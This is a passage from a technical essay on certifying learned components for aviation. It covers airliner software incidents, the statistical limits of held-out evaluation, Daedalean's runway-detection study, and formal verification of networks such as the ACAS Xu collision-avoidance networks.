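| Case | What went wrong | Kind of error | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 | A counter overflowed | Probably code | Code review; a test near the counter's limit |
| Boeing 777 | The software forgot a failed sensor after a restart | Missing detailed requirement | Review of software requirements; a test with a restart between two failures |
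| Qantas 72 | The computers accepted a false value after 1.2 seconds | Wrong requirement | Better failure analysis; a test with repeated spikes |
| 737 MAX | MCAS trusted one sensor and relied on quick action by the pilots | Wrong system requirements and safety assessment | More realistic safety assessment and simulator trials |
| A320 | Radiation may have corrupted flight-control data | Unsettled | Tests with corrupted data; review of what the update changed |

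Only the 787 case looks like a plain coding error, and Boeing found it in a laboratory. Five famous cases cannot show what proportion of software problems are coding errors, but the ATSB reports widespread agreement that when software contributes to accidents and serious incidents, the requirements are usually at fault. In aerospace, the faulty requirements are mostly incomplete, especially about how systems interact and about states that the software cannot handle. The ATSB adds that nobody has systematically evaluated how software design problems contribute to flight-control incidents.

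This pattern could mean that DO-178C is good at removing coding errors, leaving mostly requirement errors. But the record looks good partly because of how people classify failures. If a program does something dangerous that no requirement forbids, they can blame the requirements and count the verification as a success.

Verifying software against its requirements is not enough to make an aircraft safe, since the programs involved in the Qantas flight 72 and 737 MAX accidents met their requirements. Developers of a neural network have even less to verify against, because its requirements are usually incomplete from the start.

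### Why the record is hard to interpret

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report on a 2014 workshop about whether software safety standards work. They find little compelling evidence that the standards work, and describe relying on them anyway as an experiment. The experiment has no control group of similar airliners whose software makers ignored the guidance. Careful developers may both follow a standard and write good software, so their care, rather than the standard, could explain the good record. Several participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without any standard.

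A standard might also help indirectly, by keeping incompetent companies out of the market or giving regulators a reason to demand a safer design. Graydon and Holloway argue that knowing why a standard works is essential, because a seemingly harmless change could remove whatever has been keeping people safe. Replacing detailed requirements with training data is a much bigger change than the ones they had in mind.

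The record also leaves out many near misses. In September 2006, two years before the Qantas upset, the same unit on the same aircraft sent similar false data. Maintenance staff tested it, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service. The manufacturers told the ATSB they would probably never hear of such an event if a ground test found no fault. The airline's history for each unit included reported problems only if they led to the unit's removal.

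Flight hours are also evidence only about the software version in use at the time. After the 777 upset, the FAA made airlines go back to version 03, because versions 04 to 07 had exposed the old error. Twenty years later, airlines replaced L104 on the A320 with an earlier version for a similar reason. In both cases, service experience with the earlier software had not revealed the problem that appeared in the later version.

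Rushby himself doubts how relevant the record is to new kinds of systems and new methods of assurance. The hours flown by hand-written software cannot be counted toward a runway-finding network, and retraining the network would restart its own count. Its hours would also be hard to interpret, because the network could draw a box around the wrong strip of tarmac without producing a fault message. The airline would then learn of the mistake only if a pilot or another system noticed it.

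## What held-out evaluation measures and what it leaves open

A new network has no service record, so its developers rely mostly on *held-out evaluation*, which averages its errors on images that they kept out of training. Write *f*(*x*) for the correct answer on an image *x*, *g*(*x*) for the network's answer, and *m* for a measure of the difference. The score estimates the *out-of-sample error*:

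*E* = the average of *m*(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) over images *x* drawn from *P*

Here *P* is the distribution the held-out images came from. If *m* is 1 for an unacceptable answer and 0 for an acceptable one, and each input is as frequent in *P* as in operation, then *E* is the failure probability that Bensalem and colleagues define. In practice, developers determine *P* when they decide which images to collect and which to hold out.

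That decision can change the score a great deal, as a study for the FAA by the Zurich company Daedalean shows. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system for light aircraft that takes six images a second. One network finds the runway. A second takes a small crop around the runway and outputs six numbers that describe the runway's geometry, including the position of the threshold, where the landing surface begins. A formula turns these numbers into the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the result over time.

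The team labelled more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports and held out several sets of about 2,000. These were the second network's errors in locating the threshold at one stage of training:

| Held-out images | Half of the errors are below | 95% of the errors are below | Errors within the network's stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 pixels | 18.3 pixels | 76% |
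| Other approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 pixels | 31.9 pixels | 80% |
| Other approaches in Florida | 1.8 pixels | 12.9 pixels | 63% |
| Other approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 pixels | 51.6 pixels | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels | 27% |

Every row is a held-out score for the same network. The random images are an easy test because the camera may have taken them a fraction of a second before or after a training image. On new runways, the typical error was 11 times as large as on the random images. The network also outputs an error margin with each answer. These margins should contain about 68% of the errors, but on new runways they contained 27%, so they were much too narrow where the network was least accurate.

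Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways. They suggested more varied data, a simpler network or stronger alterations to the training images.

### Bounds from test images and bounds from training

A finite test can be lucky, so developers add a safety margin to the measured error rate. For a network that they fixed before the test, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin. With *n* independent test images and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

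true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* )

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. If the network made no errors on them, the 3/*N* rule gives a tighter bound of 0.03%. Neither calculation depends on the size of the network, but both require images that were not used in training.

A *training-based generalisation bound* tries to do without those images and works from the error on the training set. The difficulty is that training picked this particular network because it did well on those images. One remedy is to make the bound hold for every network that training could have picked. If there are *M* of them, the margin becomes

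√( ln(*M*/δ) / 2*n* )

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 200,000 training images, the margin is about 740 percentage points. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the bound is *vacuous*, meaning true but uninformative. The developers would need about 4.4 billion images to reduce the margin to five points.

Researchers have found tighter bounds that use properties of the trained network, such as how much they can compress it without changing its answers. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2019 result for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that networks sort into categories. The bound guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5%, while the measured accuracy was 65%.

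EASA (2024) managed a more recent project, MLEAP, in which the risk-management company Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years looking for practical ways to assess learned components. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* that some bounds were precise for moderately sized networks in aviation tasks but inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with performance on new data, so a developer who trusted them would prefer the worse network.

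Balduzzi and colleagues recommend getting the actual figure from test images, and using training-based bounds only to look for signs that a network is too complex for its data. The figure for a large runway detector therefore still has to come from a test.

### From images to approaches and flight hours

Suppose a runway detector handles 10,000 independent images without an error. The 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is then about 3 in 10,000 images. At 10 images a second, the detector processes 36,000 images an hour, so the bound allows about 11 errors an hour. The detector may do far better, but the test cannot rule out that many errors.

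Counting the images with errors does not show whether the errors were isolated or consecutive. A filter would smooth away eleven isolated errors, but if the eleven formed about one second of consistently wrong positions on a single approach, it might pass them on to the autopilot.

Successive frames are also far from independent. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long errors persisted and found that they became effectively uncorrelated after about three seconds. At six images a second, 18 frames therefore carry roughly as much information as one. An approach lasts about 90 seconds and yields 540 images, equivalent by this measure to about 30 independent ones. Those 30 still share the same runway, weather and time of day.

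The approach is a better unit to count than the image. A developer can count an approach as failed if the system gave dangerously wrong guidance for long enough to matter, whatever happened in individual frames. The Daedalean team flew about 40 approaches in Florida to collect some 20,000 images. If a network handled all of them correctly, counting images would give an upper bound of 1.5 errors per 10,000 images, but counting approaches would give a much weaker bound, a failure probability of about 7% per approach.

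Twenty-five of those approaches were to the same runway, so they provide little evidence about other runways. The natural unit for a claim about unfamiliar airports is the airport, and LARD 2.0 held out about 130 of them. A detector that succeeded at all of these could still fail at 2.3% of airports, even if the team had drawn the 130 at random.

The next table compares a test of 10,000 images without an error with a test of 10,000 approaches without a failure. It assumes that each flight lasts an hour and ends in one 90-second approach, during which the detector processes 900 images. The image test result is consistent with up to about 0.27 errors per flight, and the approach test result is consistent with up to 0.0003 failures per flight.

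| Software level | Target per flight hour | 10,000 images: bound exceeds target by | 10,000 approaches: bound exceeds target by | Flawless approaches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 270 times | Target met | 3,000 |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 27,000 times | 30 times | 300,000 |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 million times | 3,000 times | 30 million |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 270 million times | 300,000 times | 3 billion |

The image column counts every wrong frame as a failure, which can overstate how often a system with a filter fails. That objection does not apply to the approach column.

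Balduzzi and colleagues assigned levels to two uses of their system. If it only advises a pilot in clear daylight, they classify wrong guidance without a warning as major, which leads to Level C, because they expect the pilot to look outside, see the mistake and correct the approach. If the system lands the aircraft by itself and nothing detects the wrong guidance, they classify the failure as catastrophic, which leads to Level A.

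They also estimated that collecting a million images takes 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators need about six weeks to label them. At that rate, labelling every image from the 300,000 approaches in the Level C row would take the same 20 people about 31 years. A team could avoid much of this labelling by comparing only the system's final position with an independent navigation source, but it would still have to fly or simulate the approaches.

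### Rare conditions and incomplete data

Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of images taken in clear air and 5% of those taken in haze, and 2% of the test images are hazy. Its average failure rate on the test set is 0.2%, and half of the failures come from the hazy images. At an airport where 30% of images are hazy, the same detector fails on 1.6% of images, eight times its failure rate on the test set.

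This is one kind of *distribution shift*. In the notation of EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the full report of the MLEAP project, the distribution of inputs, *P*(*X*), has changed, but the right answer for each input, *P*(*Y*|*X*), has not. The new runways in Daedalean's data are a harder case because nobody had measured a separate failure rate for them, so developers had no rate to reweight.

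Galibert and colleagues raise a similar concern about a network that detects damage on aircraft. The project aimed for 95% accuracy, and they ask how the 5% of errors would be distributed across types of damage. A second inspection may catch the errors if the network misses a few dents of every kind, but a network with the same accuracy could miss nearly all lightning strikes, which would be a serious gap.

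Developers can report a separate score for each condition if they have enough images of it. A condition that occurs once in 1,000 images will appear about ten times in a representative test set of 10,000. If the component handles all ten correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in that condition is still 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% requires about 300 such images with no failures. Developers can get them by collecting about 300,000 representative images or by searching specifically for the rare condition.

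If developers deliberately collect extra data on rare conditions, the overall average error no longer estimates the failure rate in service unless they weight each condition by its real frequency, which they then have to know. EASA describes this as a necessary trade-off between *representativeness*, meaning that the data match the frequencies of operation, and coverage of rare cases. *Completeness*, meaning that the data cover the whole operational design domain, is a separate requirement. A dataset with one image of every condition could be complete but very unrepresentative.

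Balduzzi and colleagues tried to quantify completeness. They divided the range of each quantity describing the aircraft's position into ten intervals, which split the permitted space into 1,000 boxes. About 700 contained at least one image. Most of the empty boxes were dangerous places to fly, such as steep approaches well to one side of the runway. Separate plots showed too few images in bad weather, none of runways wider than 50 metres, and a need for desert backgrounds.

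The 70% coverage depends on how finely the space is divided. With a single interval per quantity, coverage is always 100%. With ten intervals for each of six quantities, there would be a million boxes, and 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth of them. A box counts as covered even if it holds only one image. The measure is useful for finding gaps, and the team used it to guide further data collection, but no particular value shows that the data are sufficient. Balduzzi and colleagues say that their data were not complete enough, and they left the comparison with operational frequencies to a production-level project.

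The MLEAP team looked for better measures of data completeness and representativeness. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence them, reviewed over 80 references, and tried the most promising methods on aviation data. According to Galibert and colleagues, none of the tools isolated even a subset of those factors, and all needed careful expert interpretation. Methods for tables of numbers and for images gave some useful results, but those for speech did not. Part of the problem may have no technical solution, because, as EASA notes, an objective estimate requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of what the data are supposed to represent.

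### Wrong labels and reused test images

Held-out evaluation compares the network's outputs with labels, which can be wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at the images with the largest errors and found that in some, the network had located the runway correctly and the annotator's label was wrong. Others showed runways that were very far away or so close that they lay outside the system's limits.

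Random labeling errors mostly make a network look worse. If 1% of labels are wrong, a perfect network will seem to fail on about 100 images out of 10,000, and these false failures can hide the few real ones that matter. Developers usually respond by rechecking the labels the network disagreed with, so they correct the errors that counted against it and leave the ones where the network made the same mistake.

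Systematic labeling mistakes are more dangerous. If every annotator marks the runway threshold at the wrong painted line, the network will learn to do the same and will score very well against their labels. Daedalean kept annotators separate from developers, who inspected a small random sample of each batch and could only accept or reject the whole batch. It also compared the labels with satellite positioning data. Simulated images avoid the problem because the program draws the runway at an exactly known position, but they don't come from the aircraft's camera, so Daedalean kept them in a separate held-out set.

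A test set also loses value each time developers use it to choose between networks. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that each fail on slightly more than 3 images in 10,000. Each has nearly a 5% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 images. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64%. The team would probably select that network and report, with 95% confidence, that it fails on at most 3 images in 10,000, which is false.

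The team can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% by 20, which roughly doubles the bound to 6 in 10,000. But the correction works only if the test results did not influence how the team built the networks. If the team studies the failures and retrains, the test images gradually start to act as training images, and the team can no longer correct the bound simply by counting attempts.

Developers therefore usually divide their data into a training set, a *validation set* for comparing candidates, and a *test set* for evaluating the one they choose. EASA and Daedalean included this division in a development process they proposed in 2020, in the first of two joint reports on design assurance for neural networks. They called the process *W-shaped* because it adds a second V to the usual V-shaped diagram of aircraft development, in which requirements run down one side and the matching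 checks run up the other. The extra steps are collecting data, planning and carrying out training, and checking the trained network. After moving the network to the aircraft's computer, the developers check it again, and an independent review then examines whether they used the data correctly throughout.

The second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), comes from a project that ended in 2021. It allows developers to evaluate several networks on the test set, but warns that the guarantees may become invalid unless they control this carefully.

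Daedalean's procedure for the FAA study was to set some recordings aside straight after the flight and leave them unlabelled until the final check. The project never reached that check. The system was still in design and a test set would have cost too much, so the team used the validation data instead. The team had already used these images to help choose the network, which makes the scores less trustworthy than those from an untouched test set.

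### A guarantee about the average error

Balduzzi and colleagues went on to calculate what such a test could guarantee. They divided each error by the uncertainty that the network had stated for it, and assumed that the results followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ below 5. With *n* independent images, the true average then lies within

√2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √*n*

of the measured one, except with probability δ. (The function erf⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, apart from a factor of √2.) They set δ so low that the chance of any of their twelve intervals being wrong was at most 10⁻⁷. For a million images, the margin is about 0.029. One of the six outputs had a measured average of 0.284, for example, so its true average would lie between 0.255 and 0.313.

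The 10⁻⁷ is the probability of having drawn a misleading set of test images, whereas the similar-looking target for hazardous failures is a rate per hour. The guarantee also concerns the average and spread of the errors, but a landing system is most dangerous when it makes a rare, very large error. If the errors were normally distributed, their average and spread could be used to estimate how often such large errors occur, but the team's plots departed from a normal distribution mainly at the extremes, where those errors lie.

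The million-image test set was also hypothetical, and the team assumed, "optimistically" in its own word, that it would give the same results as the validation data. All six validation sets together had about 12,000 images. Even if every image were independent, the margin would be about nine times as wide as with a million. The team also left out one runway because the errors there were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data, although an airline would want to know about that runway in particular.

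Finally, the team showed how to simulate whole approaches without new images, by adding random errors of this kind to the correct positions and running the filter on the result. However, the simulation drew a new error for each frame, whereas the measured errors persisted for about three seconds. A filter is much better at removing errors that change from frame to frame than errors that persist, so the simulation probably overstates the system's performance. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend accounting for the correlation between errors in successive frames in a complete analysis.

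### Unfamiliar images and the flight tests

All these figures depend on the images in flight resembling those in the test. Cima and colleagues call checking this "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data". Daedalean built an *out-of-distribution detector*, which scores how unusual each image is and rejects any image that scores above a threshold.

The team tested the detector on crops from flights in which the first network had mistaken something else for a runway. At the chosen threshold, the detector accepted 96.4% of the valid runway images, and 98.6% of the images it accepted were valid. At a higher threshold, it accepted 99.1% of the valid images, but only 87.6% of the images it accepted were valid. The valid images it rejected showed runways that were hard to see, very far away or very close.

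These are good results for one kind of unfamiliar image, which the team had already encountered and collected. They do not show how the detector would respond to a kind that nobody had thought of. The detector was also not meant to reject new runways. The team counted its validation images as valid, including those of runways absent from training, on which the second network's errors were much larger.

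The FAA observed two flights of the system, with eighteen approaches, in Florida on 31 March 2021. The system worked on two of four approaches to a Vero Beach runway that was absent from its training data. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system detected that its uncertainty was high and gave no guidance. It did well on another new runway despite severe sun glare. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like a runway.

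Some of the problems came from the onboard computer and the runway database rather than the networks' accuracy on images. The computer was slow, so the first network ran only once every 1.4 seconds, and the system lost the runway for a few seconds in sharp turns. An incorrect runway width in the database made the system underestimate its distance and height. A held-out score from a development computer would reflect neither problem, which is one reason the second EASA–Daedalean report calls for checking that a network's guarantees still hold on the aircraft.

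AVweb (2022) carried a press release about the study that described robust performance. The flights were a useful demonstration and exposed failures that the image scores had not. But they were too few to provide strong statistical evidence, since even eighteen flawless approaches would have been consistent with a failure probability of up to 15%. The out-of-distribution detector was also switched off because the team had not finished it.

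### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two networks can have the same held-out score and fail on different images. Earlier research showed that copies of a network trained from different random starting weights reach similar accuracy but fail in different ways. Balduzzi and colleagues relied on this finding. They trained several such copies, combined their answers, and treated disagreement between the copies as a sign of uncertainty. They found more disagreement than they had expected and thought it might indicate some instability.

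The training data and the score do not determine a single network, so training can produce many that do equally well on held-out images but behave differently elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in 2020. For example, one runway detector might rely on the edges of the runway and another on the lights beside it. Their scores would be the same as long as every runway in the data had lights. A developer who looked only at the score would have no reason to prefer the first detector and would not notice if retraining replaced it with the second.

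Daedalean's team looked for such differences by blurring parts of the image. It moved a blurred 8-by-8-pixel square across each 128-by-128-pixel crop and recorded how much the computed position changed. The network responded mainly to the runway's corners and lines, and to the horizon. In most cases, blurring the whole runway increased the error much more than blurring everything else. On one approach at Buochs, however, the surroundings became more important as the aircraft got closer. Balduzzi and colleagues think the method provides evidence that the network uses the right features, but doesn't prove that it will work on new runways.

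Changes much smaller than a blurred square can alter a network's output, as in the adversarial examples that Sun and colleagues found. Such pairs of nearly identical images hardly affect an average over ordinary images, because ordinary images rarely include them. Rain on the lens or a slightly different camera might still produce one. Balduzzi and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes among the properties that a full project would study, but they did not test it.

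The MLEAP team compared ways to do this. More testing is the simplest, but it cannot cover every combination of slight changes. Mathematical proof can cover all the changes within a stated limit, but Galibert and colleagues found that for most networks it works only around one chosen image at a time.

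## Formal proof of neural-network properties

DO-333 already lets developers of hand-written software replace some tests with proofs, which can cover every input in a range at once. To do the same for a neural network, an engineer chooses a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, and asks whether

*g*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*

where *g*(*x*) is the network's output. An input in *X* whose output falls outside *Y* is a *counterexample*. Testing can find counterexamples, while a verification tool tries either to find one or to show that none exists.

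### Bounding a two-neuron network

Suppose a tiny network converts an aircraft's sideways offset from the runway centreline into a distance. The offset *x* runs from −1 (100 metres left) to 1 (100 metres right). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a network with the same weights as an example:

*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = *a* + *b*

For *x* = 0.4, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0, so *y* is 0.4. For *x* = −0.4, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.4, so *y* is again 0.4. The engineer wants to show that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A tester could try a million offsets without seeing an output above 1, but infinitely many offsets between those would remain untested.

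The simplest proof method carries a range of values through the network, one layer at a time. These ranges are called *interval bounds*.

| | All offsets | Only *x* ≥ 0 | Only *x* ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| *a* | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| *y* = *a* + *b* | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

When all offsets are handled together, the bound on *y* is 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The neurons cannot both reach 1 for the same *x*, but the intervals do not reflect this. The engineer can tighten the bound by *splitting* on the first neuron, which means treating the offsets that switch it on separately from those that switch it off. In both cases *y* is at most 1, and together they cover every offset, so the property holds.

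Another remedy, *linear bound propagation*, is to write each bound as a linear function of *x*. The function max(0, *z*), known as a *ReLU*, never exceeds (*z* + 1)/2 when *z* is between −1 and 1, so *a* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and shows that *a* + *b* is at most 1, without any splitting. The strongest current tools use this method first and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

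### Why the general problem is hard

Interval bounds are *sound*, meaning that any property they prove is true, because they include every value the network can produce. They are not *complete*, meaning that they sometimes fail to settle whether a property holds. Splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula that standard algorithms can check exactly. But 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

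Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle of a type called 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or *r*". Writing true as 1 and false as 0, one neuron can compute a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − *p* − *q* − *r*)

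The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. If the network adds up the results for *n* clauses, the total is *n* only when every clause is satisfied. Further neurons can reject inputs other than 0 and 1. A fast method for verifying all ReLU networks would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. This difficulty applies to the worst case, and many networks that engineers care about are much easier to verify.

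### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. As a possible replacement for the table, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

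Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in the networks. Their tool, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, only after repairing that neuron five times. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds on the neurons' values were often enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

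| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
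| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| With large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Three more checks of consistent advice in a region | 1 each | All proved | 83 hours |

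Altogether, Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, found counterexamples for 36, and ran out of time on five.

The 35 counterexamples to the second property arose because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the property was unnecessary. The other counterexample was a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

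These networks were small even by 2017 standards, but general-purpose tools could hardly handle them. In a separate trial of eight simple queries with a four-hour limit on each, the best general-purpose tool solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query.

### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have held an annual competition for such tools since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, either proving the property or finding a counterexample, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. These problems included the property on which Reluplex had timed out.

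The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main part of the competition, or 95%. However, 1,080 of those concerned very small networks for classifying sentences. Its results varied more on other tasks, some of them from a second part of the competition:

| Task | Network parameters | Input values | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
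| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Small photographs in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Small photographs, with a transformer network | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The tool handled the largest network easily, partly because some of its 18 problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers were far smaller but use more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this task, had removed the easiest problems. The team had also proposed and filtered both sets of small photographs, so these shares are not estimates of how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images.

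The task closest to finding a runway used a simplified object detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. For each image, the tool had to prove that at least one box would still identify the same object after any small change to the pixels. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 images. Another network, supplied by Collins Aerospace, takes 1.2 million input values, about as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. All six problems for that network ended in counterexamples.

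*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger contest, with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The largest network still had 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

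A false proof is worse than no answer, so the competition gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2025 the organisers first accepted only counterexamples that worked exactly on their own computers. Under that rule, three tools gave 62 results that were wrong or lacked a counterexample. When the organisers then allowed a tolerance of one millionth, five tools gave 495 such results. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not claim to be sound, gave 437 of them. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

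Some of the other errors came from tools that are meant to give proofs. In one set of 50 problems, every property had a counterexample that the designers had made hard to find. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. On the photographs in 100 categories, NNV reported that 190 of 200 properties held, although α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflicted with a counterexample. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

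Developers would have to qualify such a tool before using its results as evidence for an aircraft. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want to require each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. The checker could be much simpler than the tool, and it would catch an error in the search for a proof.

### ForMuLA and the draft aviation standard

Collins Aerospace and EASA ran a project, ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), to examine how these methods could help with approval, and published the report in April 2023. According to Cofer, they proposed formal methods as an expected way to meet several of EASA's main objectives for learned components. They tried the methods on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing, from recent sensor readings. Airlines could use the estimate to replace a part when it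 needs replacing instead of on a fixed schedule.

The project checked whether small changes in the readings could move the estimate too far, and whether it moved in the right direction. For example, signs of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life. Collins also supplied three networks of this kind to the competition, each with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. In the competition version, a robustness property might let 16 readings vary by up to 40%. Other properties required the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings were in given ranges.

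In 2025, six of the seven tools solved all 62 of these problems, proving 39 properties and finding counterexamples to 23. The designers varied how demanding the properties were, so the number of counterexamples is weak evidence of whether the networks are fit for use. But each counterexample gives the developers a specific set of readings to investigate, unlike an average error on held-out data.

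Proof can also reveal the kind of unintended behaviour that traceability and structural coverage no longer catch in a network. Cofer describes an analysis in which a tool called Marabou checked a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

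SAE, an American standards body, and EUROCAE are drafting a standard for learned components in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. In the 2023 outline that Cofer presents, developers have to show three things about a trained network to rule out unintended behaviour:

- *Generalisation*: it responds properly to inputs that lie between its training examples.
- *Stability*: small changes around a training example do not cause large changes in the output.
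- *Robustness*: it responds properly near the edge of its operational design domain.

They must then show that the version on the aircraft's computer keeps these properties. Cofer lists formal methods among the tools for generalisation and robustness, and an episode of EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025) discusses their use in the draft.

Cofer thinks a simple network could be approved even at Level A if its developers can justify the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. They could do this with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data. He calls a network simple if its inputs are a few sensor readings, each with a known minimum and maximum, and he excludes networks that take images.

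### Properties for camera images

When engineers can state a property exactly, proof removes Dijkstra's limit on testing. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The proof covered every distance, angle and speed in the stated ranges, so it did not depend on having a large enough or representative sample. Engineers must still show that the property is the right one. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the network's advice, for example, but noted that someone would still have to verify that following it keeps the aircraft apart.

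For a runway detector, the set *X* should contain every image of a runway within the operational design domain, and *Y* should contain the correct bounding box for each image. An engineer cannot define either set in terms of pixels, which is why a network was trained, and a faster verification tool would not supply the missing definitions. Bensalem and colleagues argue that this lack of specifications makes ultra-high reliability unlikely for learned systems, although it is possible for conventional systems, which have them.

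Researchers therefore usually prove the weaker property that the network's answer stays the same for all images very close to a chosen one. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels may stay the same, or rise or fall by one brightness level out of 255. A single proof then covers 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ images, a number with about 72,000 digits. But the proof may not cover the next frame from the same camera, because as the aircraft moves forward, pixels along the edge of the runway change from grass to tarmac, and their values change by far more than one level.

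Such a proof also assumes that the network's output for the chosen image is correct. If the network wrongly classifies a motorway as a runway in that image, a tool can prove that it makes the same error for every nearby image.

A team could repeat the proof for each of its held-out images, but the result would still be a statistical claim that depends on the images being representative. If the proof succeeded on 10,000 independent images, the 3/*N* rule would give 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 0.03% of new images from the same distribution. This is a stronger result than 10,000 passed tests, because each proof covers the whole neighbourhood around an image.

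### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

An engineer could instead state the property in terms of the scene. An engineer cannot list all images of a runway, but can list the aircraft's possible positions and angles. If a mathematical model turns each position and angle into an image, a tool can analyse the model and the network together, with position and angle as the inputs.

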